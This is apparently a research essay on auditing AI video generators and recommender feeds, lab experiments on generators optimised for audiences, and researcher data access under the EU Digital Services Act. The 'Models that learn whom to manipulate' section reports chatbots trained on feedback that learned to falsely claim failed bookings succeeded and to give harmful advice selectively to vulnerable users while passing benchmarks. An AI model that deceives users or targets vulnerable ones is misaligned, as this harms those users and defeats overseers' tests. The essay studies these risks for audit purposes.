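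The changing catalogue was a bigger problem on Sora than on YouTube. Sora gained about 61,000 public videos a day, so the feeds of test accounts run a week apart would have drawn on different sets of videos. But Coignion and colleagues showed that outsiders could record public posts as they appeared. An auditor who did this while running the test accounts could have measured the share of harmful clips among all public posts, a baseline that the TikTok counts lacked.

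Personas work less well when users generate images on request. A persona describes a viewer, but the main victim of a Grok image is the person depicted, who may never see it on a feed. Auditors therefore have to count the people depicted as well as the viewers. Fontana and colleagues found that about 86% of the abusive conversations targeted one person and about 81% of the targets appeared to be women. They also classified nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, though their model identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

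Auditors also can't learn what the generator would make for an account if the account only scrolls. They need to give it a creation rule that specifies what to ask for, whether to try again after a refusal and whether to post the result. A fixed list of single prompts may be too simple, because three-quarters of the abusive conversations with Grok involved at least two kinds of edit, such as a change of clothes and a change of pose. Many of these edits would look harmless alone, so a test account would have to make several requests in a row, as real users do.

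Auditors can't request sexual images of children, or of real people who have not consented, to find out whether a filter works. For these harms, they have to study what other people have made, as in the counts of Grok's images, or rely on tests that the company runs under legal supervision.

Creating a video can also change the account's own feed. OpenAI listed a user's posts and remixes among the signals that could personalise the Sora feed. If an auditor made a school-shooting video and the feed then showed more violence, the recommender might have been responding to that video. This is unlikely to explain the recommendations that Ekō's accounts received within minutes of sign-up, but it could affect anything they saw later. Auditors can avoid the problem by browsing with each account before creating anything on it.

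Auditors can also measure how making and posting videos affects the feed by splitting the accounts into three groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accounts that only watch see 4 harmful clips per 1,000, accounts that make videos but keep them as drafts see 7, and accounts that post their videos see 9. Making videos would then add 3 harmful clips per 1,000 and posting them another 2, perhaps because other people's replies and remixes give the recommender more data. This design was possible on Sora, where users chose whether to share each video, but it isn't possible with Grok on X, which posts its answer publicly as soon as it makes the image.

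Another drawback of posting test videos is that real people may see them. The videos can also reach the comparison accounts and make the groups more alike. Ekō's 22 videos would have been a tiny part of one day's supply on Sora. But if only 40 clips existed on some narrow theme, adding 22 would have increased the supply by more than half, and the auditor might have measured the effect of the audit. An auditor could more safely post clips on a harmless theme, such as an obscure hobby, and watch how they spread, although the recommender might treat harmful clips differently.

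Meta's Vibes is one place to try these methods now that Sora is gone. Like Sora, it recommends new AI videos based on what people have already engaged with, as Fortune (2025) reported. No audit of Vibes comparable to Ekō's appears to have been published, so what outsiders know about its recommendations comes mostly from Meta's own descriptions. Sora lasted less than seven months, so anyone auditing Vibes would do well to save its public posts from the first day.

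## Laboratory experiments that connect a generator to an audience or a ranker

Outsiders could not change what the Sora feed rewarded, but researchers can control the rewards in a laboratory. Some experiments test for adaptation by retraining a generator on an audience's choices. Others test for a form of selection by having a ranker choose between human-made and machine-made items.

### Training a model to win an audience

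In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

For each source text, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 audience members, each with a short biography, who commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou used these reactions to train the model in two ways. "Rejection fine-tuning" trained it on the message that most of the audience picked and discarded the other. "Text feedback" also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

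The trained and untrained versions then competed for the same audience. El and Zou report a 7.5% "engagement boost", which means the trained model won 57.5% of the contests, compared with the 50% expected if the two versions were equally good.

To measure misbehaviour, GPT-4o answered a fixed question about each message. The disinformation question asked whether the message contained numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source. The populism question looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". For sales, GPT-4o had to say whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive business conduct, which is not quite the same as asking whether the pitch itself was deceptive. These are the results for text feedback:

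| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Share of messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7%, 7.2%; populism: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1%, 6.4%; populism: 23.0%, 25.0% |
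| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7%, 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6%, 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8%, 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0%, 1.4% |

Most of the flagged shares rose, but the paper's summary makes the trade-off look simpler than it was by pairing results from different models or training methods. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from Llama with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, describe one model trained in one way.

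### Large percentages from small numbers

The 188.6% increase amounts to about three more posts in every 100. Populism in Qwen's election messages also rose by about three in 100, but it started at 26.7%, so the relative increase was only 11.9%. The percentages alone would therefore make one problem seem to have grown 16 times as much as the other. An increase of three in 100 could still matter, because on a platform with a million such posts a day it would affect 30,000 of them.

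The sales result is much weaker. Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained versions had the same rate. Qwen's increase, from 0.9% to 1.3%, is also hard to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, an auditor would need about 13,000 independent pitches from each version.

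The disinformation question is also a crude measure. One trained model wrote that a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, when the article gave a toll of at least 78. That post counts as disinformation, but a false accusation without a number would not.

Flagged messages can't explain most of the gains. Even if every flagged post from the trained Qwen had won its contest, instead of half, that would account for only 2.4 of the 7.5 points. Llama became more popular on social media while adding fewer invented numbers. The models may have won mainly through style. If so, the extra disinformation was a side effect rather than a requirement for winning, and different training might avoid it.

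### Do people reward the same things?

The two sample biographies that El and Zou published for their simulated audience describe fictional characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The simulated social media users saw two posts but not the article the posts were based on, so they could not recognize an invented death toll. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things from elsewhere and might punish fabrication.

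The results also changed with the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Populism rose by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. If success required disinformation, the models should have produced more of it for this audience too.

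El and Zou tested real people only on the sales task. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% from the simulated buyers. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent. If choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error would be nearly 7 points, so the result would be compatible with no preference. Participants weren't asked to judge honesty, so the experiment can't show whether they liked the misleading pitches.

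Exaggeration may work especially well on AI audiences. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes a simulated market in which platforms pitch products to a shopper's AI agent. In a version without a reputation system, when platforms with different pitch styles offered the agent's top-ranked product, the exaggerated pitch won 79.7% of the time. El and Zou point out that if people let AI assistants shop for them, a simulated buyer becomes a fair model of a real one.

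### Ads trained on real clicks

Meta has trained a generator on the reactions of real people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. All the researchers work or used to work at Meta.

Advertisers on Facebook often test several texts with the same picture and target audience. The team trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of these texts, all written by people, to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate. The model was right for about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The team then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly. Eventually, the text began to include irrelevant or repetitive passages, even though the scores could still rise. The team therefore used a second reward model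 and human raters to decide which version to keep.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated selected ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the older model, a relative increase of 6.7% (95% confidence interval: about 1% to 13%). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though not more ads.

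This experiment provides far better evidence than a simulation would that a generator can learn what an audience responds to. It provides no evidence about harm, because the team measured clicks, views and the number of ads and versions. They did not report whether the new texts made more false claims, or whether people bought anything or regretted it. Herlihy and colleagues warn that rewarding content for engagement can encourage advertisers to write clickbait, and successful clickbait would look like an improvement if judged by click rate. Meta could check the 640,000 ad versions from the experiment using questions like El and Zou's, and that number should be enough to detect even small changes.

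The study compared two AI models, so it can't show what would have happened with human-written ads alone. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran and may have rejected some misleading suggestions.

Part of the increase may come from Meta's delivery system, which favours the versions of an ad that perform best. With more versions to choose from, it could find a better one even if the average text were no better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AdLlama raised the click rate by 0.05 points when Meta showed all versions equally often and by 0.2 points when the system chose among them. The 0.15-point difference would be an interaction between the generator and the ranker. Meta could measure this interaction by randomising both the delivery method and the model, but Jiang and colleagues varied only the model.

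### Models that learn whom to manipulate

An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to get approval from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, and the team then trained it to produce more conversations like those with the best feedback and fewer like those with the worst.

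In one set of conversations, users asked a chatbot for help with bookings, but the booking tool always failed and users could not see the error. They gave poor feedback when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another set, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs, gambling or violence. When users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so.

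The team then had only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful advice. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful advice while behaving normally with the other users. It could still do this when the profiles did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

A test of the chatbot alone could easily miss this. Suppose the trained model gives harmful advice to 80% of vulnerable users and to nobody else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the overall rate is 1.6%, and a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 20% chance of missing the harmful advice. A test with only ordinary profiles would always miss it. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling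 users what they want to hear).

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. When safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour hardly fell, although benchmark scores improved. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then discouraged more users from booking, which was harder for the filter to catch.

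Williams and colleagues designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. They argue that a very small number is enough, which seems right if the model can distinguish them from other users. Their experiment has no feed, but something similar could happen in a feed that generated videos for individual viewers. If a few viewers lingered on clips of thin bodies, a generator that learned from watch time could make more of those clips for them and leave everyone else's videos unchanged.

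### Pressure without training

The people or programs that prompt a generator can respond to incentives even when the generator doesn't change. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models choose memes about news events to post in online communities. When told in the prompt that they had to meet a target to stay in the game, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's share of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%. The increase appeared in the first round, before the models had any results to learn from.

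Sakib and colleagues decided in advance that harmful memes would earn the most in 70% of cases, without telling the models. The experiment therefore shows only that these models acted as if harmful posts earn the most, not that such posts do. It also shows that a model's judgements of single items may reveal little about its choices. When asked about 92 memes individually, the models called 81 harmful, but under pressure in the game they mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes.

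### When rankers prefer machine-made text

A ranker can also favour generated items before any generator has adapted to it. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural search models often ranked passages written by a language model above ones with similar meanings written by people. They called this "source bias".

*Perplexity Trap* (2025) offered an explanation, concluding that search models overrate documents with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and text from such models tends to have low perplexity. The researchers had a language model rewrite documents with different amounts of randomness and compared each version's perplexity with its relevance score.

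A later paper, *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), found that the direction of the bias depends on the training data, and that perplexity does not explain it well. Training on MS MARCO, a popular search dataset, consistently made search models favour AI-written text. Training on a different human-written dataset, NQ320K, made them favour human text, and training on a third, SciFact, had no consistent effect. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that if the passages a dataset marks as relevant share superficial features with AI-written text, a search model can learn to look for those features instead of relevance.

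Some search models have source bias, but an auditor can't assume that a given recommender does, because a feed ranks by predicted engagement rather than relevance to a query. The bias could still enter a feed that uses similar models to find candidates, and training on clicks or watch time might then strengthen or reverse it.

Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 AI models to judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. Some saw correct author labels, some saw incorrect ones and some saw none. A human label raised preference by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models. A ranker that reads a platform's AI labels might therefore place labelled videos below similar unlabelled ones.

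Source bias matters most on a feed that mixes human-made and generated items. Suppose half of the available items are generated, and 10 in every 1,000 of these are harmful, compared with 2 in every 1,000 human-made ones. A neutral feed would show 6 harmful items per 1,000. A ranker that is twice as likely to show a generated item as a human-made one would show about 7.3. On a feed such as Vibes, where everything is generated, this preference would have no effect. An interaction contrast that compares a wholly human-made feed with a wholly generated one would not detect the bias, so auditors also need to test a mixed feed.

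### Rewriting for a ranker over 20 rounds

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) alternated between a ranker and a generator over repeated rounds. It used six kinds of documents, including retail listings, news and debate, with 5 to 10 documents for each search query. In each round, a Gemini model ranked the documents. From 25 features, such as length, readability and the number of statistics, a statistical model then picked the five that best separated the top 10% from the rest. A GPT model rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to make them more like the top 10% on those five features, with instructions to preserve the facts.

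A Claude model separately judged the quality of the documents. At the start, it tended to rate documents higher if they resembled the winners. After 20 rounds, this correlation was weaker for all six kinds, by 0.068 on average, so a creator who copied the winners would have had less reason to expect a better document.

The controls make this experiment more informative than most. Gao and colleagues repeated the rewriting for three kinds of document, but with random features as the target:

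| Documents | Change in correlation, ranking-based target | Change in correlation, random target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 | −0.048 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 | −0.079 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 | −0.068 |

Rewriting alone would have affected both columns, so the difference between them comes from tailoring the documents to what the ranker scores highly. The documents did not consistently get worse. Average quality barely changed for several kinds of document and improved for retail. The texts did not become much more alike either, although the "H" in CHASE stands for homogenisation. The ranker was also fixed throughout, whereas a real recommender would retrain on people's reactions to the new documents.

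*EchoTrace* (2026) proposes a way to include that retraining. In its simulation, a language-model recommender makes suggestions, and the resulting interactions become part of its next training data. Researchers can vary the share of interactions that come from these suggestions rather than from people's own behaviour. Running the simulation with different shares would show whether a small amount of AI influence fades or builds up.

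### Thirty rounds of recommendations on YouTube

Simulated users can also interact with a real recommender. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak ran 18,000 sock puppets on YouTube to test whether filters on a user's own device could make recommendations safer (*User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, presented in 2026). Each puppet first watched about 100 videos, of which 0%, 25% or 50% were harmful. It then went through 30 rounds of receiving recommendations, picking a video and adding it to its history. It was more likely to pick videos near the top of the list.

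A classifier estimated from each video's title and description how likely it was to contain physical harm, sexual harm or hate. Some puppets had no filter. For others, the software either moved riskier videos down the list or replaced harmful ones with random harmless videos. The researchers measured YouTube's list before any filtering, so a reduction means that YouTube's own recommendations had changed.

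| Harmful share of initial history | Change in harmful share of homepage, no filter | Change with riskier videos moved down |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 points | +0.8 points |
| 25% | +0.6 points | −0.9 points |
| 50% | −1.7 points | −3.1 points |

Moving videos down the list worked better than replacing them. Li and colleagues suggest that random replacements confused the recommender. Another possible reason is that the replacement filter acted only on videos with a score above 0.8, so a video with a score of 0.79 could stay at the top.

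The most worrying result is the increase for puppets that had never watched a harmful video. The behaviour rule may explain part of it, because the puppets picked videos by position, regardless of content. Without a filter, the homepages of puppets with clean histories became more harmful, and those of puppets with the most harmful histories became less so. Both changes could happen if 30 nearly random choices diluted the original history.

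The classifier was right for 93.9% of test videos, but harmful videos are much rarer on YouTube than in its balanced training data, so false alarms could make up a large part of the harmful count. In the last round, it flagged 8.5% of videos on the unfiltered homepage and 0.9% of those beside the player. Its false-alarm rate must have been below 1% for the videos beside the player, but it could have been higher on the homepage, which shows a wider variety of videos.

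This design is useful for studying repeated exposure because it records every round. Two puppets can end with the same homepage after very different exposure. If one saw a harmful share of 2% for 29 rounds and 8% in the last, its average would be 2.2%, while a puppet that saw 8% in all 30 rounds would average 8%. With a classifier for body-image videos, an auditor could use the same method to study how exposure to them accumulates.

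Li and colleagues did not vary whether the videos were human-made or generated. Auditors could test this by adapting the filter to replace every generated video with a similar human-made one for half of the puppets. They could then compare the two groups' later recommendations to see how YouTube responds to each kind of viewing. Because generated videos would remain in YouTube's catalogue, the comparison would measure the effect of a user never watching them, but not the effect of removing them from the platform.

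### Which experiments test the combination

None of these experiments measures harm under all four conditions that the interaction contrast needs.

| Experiment | What changed | What the contrast still needs |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Whether the generator trained on an audience's choices | A ranked feed and a baseline feed |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether the generator trained on clicks | A measure of harm, and a second delivery method |
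| Williams and colleagues | Whether the generator trained on feedback, and which users it met | A feed |
| Sakib and colleagues | Whether the prompt put the model under pressure | A feed whose rewards come from real reactions |
| Source bias experiments | Whether the text was human-made or generated | A measure of harm, and engagement ranking |
| Gao and colleagues | Whether rewriting aimed at what the ranker rewards | A measure of harm, and a baseline feed |
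| Li and colleagues | Which recommended videos the puppets were likely to watch | Human-made and generated videos to compare |

Gao and colleagues come closest, because their random target separates the effect of the ranking signal from the effect of rewriting. They found a weaker link between success and quality, which does not in itself harm anyone. Williams and colleagues did find a harmful interaction, but it was between training and a user's vulnerability and did not involve a ranker. The original model rarely gave harmful therapy advice to anyone, and the trained model gave it mainly to vulnerable users.

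El and Zou, and Jiang and colleagues, show only that optimising for approval changes a generator. That is still important for an audit, because it means that a generator's test results can go out of date once people start training it on reactions. It could also produce a joint effect if the feed favoured the same messages. Suppose a ranker is three times as likely to show a post with invented numbers as any other post. With Qwen's rates before and after training, the number of such posts per 1,000 would be:

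| | Baseline feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 17 | 48 |
| Trained Qwen | 48 | 131 |

The contrast is 131 − 48 − 48 + 17 = 52, with the untrained model in place of human-made content. The three-to-one preference is hypothetical, and the true ratio could be one to one, which would make the contrast zero. El and Zou could estimate the ratio for their simulated audience by counting how often posts with invented numbers beat posts without them.

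## What platforms and the law let auditors see

El and Zou could inspect every message their models wrote and every choice their simulated audience made, because they ran the whole experiment. On a live platform, companies hold these records and share few of them. An auditor who wants to trace a harm of the combination to its source needs five:

| Record | What it would show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
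| Prompts and outputs, including refusals and discarded drafts | How often the generator makes harmful items, and whether people change their prompts to suit the feed | The company that runs the generator |
| Items the recommender could have shown | The supply before ranking | The platform, if it keeps the list |
| Scores and positions | Whether ranking moved harmful items up | The platform |
| Items each user saw, and for how long | Exposure and repetition | The platform and, briefly, the user's device |
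| Reactions | What the recommender learned from | The platform, though users can request some of their own |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.1% of a generator's outputs are harmful. Uploaders favour those outputs, so 0.5% of uploads are harmful. The platform's filters reduce the share to 0.4% of eligible items, and ranking raises it to 2% of what users see. Overall, the harmful share grows 20-fold (5 × 0.8 × 5). An auditor who has only the first and last figures might attribute the whole increase to ranking, even though uploaders' choices raised the share by the same factor.

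Meta runs both the generator and the feed on Vibes, so it could assemble all five records. If someone makes a clip with OpenAI's generator and posts it on TikTok, OpenAI has the prompt and TikTok has the rest. Matching the two companies' records would require a shared identifier for the clip, such as a watermark that survived the upload.

Some records may not exist. LinkedIn's training logs leave out posts that never reached a screen, and a platform that discards its candidate lists can't recover them later. It would have to start saving them before the audit, perhaps for a small random sample of sessions.

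The totals that platforms publish are a poor substitute. Scott and Jahangir report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. They add that it is unclear whether this covers all synthetic content on the platform. TikTok had earlier reported labelling 1.3 billion videos, so the figures presumably cover different regions or kinds of label. Neither figure shows how often people saw the videos.

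### Two routes to a platform's data

Researchers once got much of their data from free tools such as research APIs, the interfaces through which platforms give approved researchers selected data. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year, as Boutopoulou recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) now gives researchers a legal claim to data from the largest services, by two routes.

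Paragraph 12 of Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers data that is publicly accessible in a platform's interface, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and use it to study systemic risks in the EU. They don't have to live in the EU or belong to a university, as Marsh and Seiling explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026).

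Paragraph 4 covers data that outsiders can't see. A national regulator vets researchers and requests the data from the platform for those it approves. This route came fully into effect only in October 2025. The data can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. An auditor can use paragraph 12 to study what people posted, but needs paragraph 4 to find out what the platform ranked and showed to whom.

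Both routes apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the threshold as monthly use by 10% of the EU population, which is about 45 million people. A new app could therefore do harm, and even close, before researchers had any right to its data. Sora closed after less than seven months.

The DSA also gives auditors a possible baseline. Designated platforms must offer at least one version of their recommender that does not use profiling. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), platforms should stop collecting personal data to profile a user while that user has this version switched on. If platforms comply, a test account's activity on the baseline feed should not affect its ranked feed. Morosini and colleagues could not rule out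 this kind of spillover on X. But the baseline feed, like Sora's non-personalised feed, may still rank posts by engagement.

### What the research APIs returned

Most platforms meet their duty under paragraph 12 through a research API. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, tested how much of what users see these APIs return. They ran a sock puppet on TikTok's For You feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and another on Instagram's Explore feed in January and February 2025, around the German one. Both accounts engaged mainly with political posts. Software saved each post as it appeared, along with all the data the platform sent to the browser. The researchers then looked for the same posts in the two companies' research tools:

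| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the feed that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields available for a retrievable post | 17% | 42% |

Bekavac and Mayer attribute the missing data to three overlapping filters. One of them, "scope narrowing", removes whole posts. TikTok's API leaves out creators under 18, and Meta's leaves out accounts with few followers. Both leave out stories and live streams, which usually disappear before the APIs add new material. Posts from a new Instagram account can take up to four days to appear in Meta's API, so if an account posts generated spam and disappears within a day, auditors may never see its posts there.

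Deleted posts are also missing. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the TikTok posts again between mid-February and early March 2025, 18% to 23% were no longer available. Of those, 32.5% to 42% had passed 100,000 plays. The 18% to 23% loss is close to the 25% of posts they could not retrieve, so deletion may explain most of TikTok's gap, although they could not separate the causes.

Such gaps would bias a measurement of harm, because platforms deliberately remove harmful posts. In the first example of the interaction contrast, a ranked feed of generated content showed 15 harmful items per 1,000. If two-thirds of harmful items had disappeared from the records of all four conditions before an auditor requested the data, the rate would appear to be about 5, and the contrast would fall from 10 to about 3. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), the DSA Transparency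 Database logs platforms' moderation decisions almost in real time. The database can help an auditor notice removals, but it can't show how many people had already seen the posts.

"Metadata stripping" removes information about the posts that remain. The data Instagram sent to the browser included fields that appear to record how Meta detected AI-generated content, whether it attached a warning for high-risk AI content and whether it made a post harder to share. Meta doesn't document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer inferred their meaning from the names. The API didn't give researchers any of these fields. With them, an auditor could compare human coders' labels with Meta's judgement of which posts were AI-generated.

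Meta allows researchers 1,000 queries a week, and TikTok allows 1,000 a day. Each test account saw 200 to 300 posts in about an hour of browsing. At an hour a day, looking up one account's posts individually would take at least 1,400 queries a week, which exceeds Meta's limit. TikTok's limit is less restrictive if researchers can fetch posts in batches. At 100 posts per request, 1,000 requests would cover a day's posts for about 400 accounts.

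The limits on combining data may be the worst of these restrictions for a joint audit. Meta forbids researchers from linking its data to outside datasets without written approval, and TikTok forbids combining it with outside information about individual users or devices. An auditor who obtained a generator's prompts from another company might not be allowed to match them to the posts.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

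The Instagram figure of 50% is out of date. It is based on Meta's earlier rule, which gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. The current cutoff of 100 followers would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the sample. According to the paper's dates, Meta had already lowered the cutoff to 1,000 followers, which would have excluded 11%, two months before the Instagram account began collecting data. Bekavac and Mayer mention a separate, higher threshold for downloading data, which may explain why they used the older number.

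The metadata figures are also rough. TikTok's 17% comes from an earlier comparison, in July 2023, that found 32 fields in the API and 186 in the data sent to a browser. Instagram's 42% comes from a single post, for which 100 of 236 fields were available. Many of the missing fields may be useless to researchers, so these percentages don't measure how much useful information is lost.

The study used one account on each platform, so it can't show how the losses vary between users. Both accounts followed election politics, when platforms may remove more posts than usual. A feed of cooking videos might lose fewer posts, and one aimed at teenagers might lose more because of TikTok's age rule. The sample size is also uncertain. The researchers report more than 4,000 posts from more than 200 hours of swiping, or about 20 an hour, which doesn't fit with 200 to 300 posts in an hour's session.

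The evidence about the rules is much stronger, because it comes mainly from the platforms' own documentation. The query limits and the restrictions on linking data would apply to any auditor, whatever had appeared in the test accounts' feeds.

### What enforcement has achieved

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in the first decision that a company had broken the DSA, as Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). Of that fine, €40 million was for failing to give researchers access to public data. The other breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive.

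The decision became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released a partly redacted copy. Marsh and Seiling used it to describe how X had handled applications. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It also steered rejected applicants towards a service that cost at least $5,000 a month.

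In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures. X promised free access and faster decisions, and agreed to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting public data from its pages). It has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures, and the Commission responded by clarifying what X had to do.

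The audit could still miss the main problem if, as Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) warn in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, the auditor checks only that X has an application form and a new contract. They want the auditor to compare what the API returns with what users see. X has promised "appropriate volumes of data", but nobody has defined the phrase, so it is unclear whether an API that returned half of the posts on people's feeds would satisfy it.

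Enforcement against Meta and TikTok has not gone as far. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that both companies had made access too burdensome and left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Meta has since made binding commitments, but these cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026). The Commission does not appear to have issued a final decision on researcher access at either company.

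### The first requests for internal data

One team applied for internal TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the request on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. The application failed on five of seven counts, as the team explains in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The regulator found, among other things, that the applicants had not proved their status as researchers, their independence from commercial interests or their ability to keep the data secure. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so less experienced applicants may find the process even harder.

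The Irish regulator also faces a long queue of data access requests. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's briefing *The DSA two year on and what's next*. In a survey the regulator published in September 2025, 103 of 116 researchers planned to apply for access within a year, and they expected to submit 602 requests in all. In May 2026, the Commission and national regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

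The Weizenbaum Institute's paper points out that applicants must also ask for specific data without knowing what a platform collects. An auditor might spend months seeking approval for candidate lists and then learn that the platform deletes them within seconds.

### What X's ranking code can settle

In January 2026, X published code for part of the recommender behind its ranked feed. Such code can show which steps a ranker takes and which reactions it tries to predict. An auditor could check whether it has a rule that treats AI-labelled posts differently, or whether it counts an abusive request to Grok as an ordinary reply.

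The feed's behavior also depends on the weights the program loads when it runs. As in the earlier example of two videos, changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts without changing the code.

Knowing the ranking weights would not be enough either, because the trained model that makes the predictions could have learned to favour generated images without any rule about AI in the code. To measure the effect, an auditor would need the code, the weights, the trained model, and a sample of users' histories and candidate posts. The auditor could then rerun the ranking with human-made posts in place of the generated ones, which would measure selection but not adaptation.

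An auditor would also have to confirm that the published code is what X actually runs. They could run the code on a live account's inputs and compare the results with that account's feed, but this would require data from inside X.

### One law for the model and another for the platform

The EU regulates generators mainly through the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can demand documents or evaluate the models itself. The Digital Services Act covers online services and requires very large platforms to assess risks from the "design or functioning of their service and its related systems" and from how people use the service.

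Suppose someone makes dieting clips with one company's generator and uploads them to TikTok. If the model is powerful enough, the AI Act requires its supplier to evaluate it. TikTok must consider the clips in its DSA risk assessment, because uploading them is a use of its service. But neither law gives TikTok a right to the prompts or the supplier a right to TikTok's viewing records. Both companies could comply without anyone measuring the interaction contrast.

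The two laws overlap when a platform has its own generator. According to the AI Act's preamble, a model built into a very large platform falls under the DSA's rules on risk, and the platform may presume it has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This presumption makes sense if the DSA assessment covers both the generator and the feed. X's 2026 risk report acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treats such images as content made elsewhere, according to Scott and Jahangir. The Commission is still investigating X over images that Grok made on X itself.

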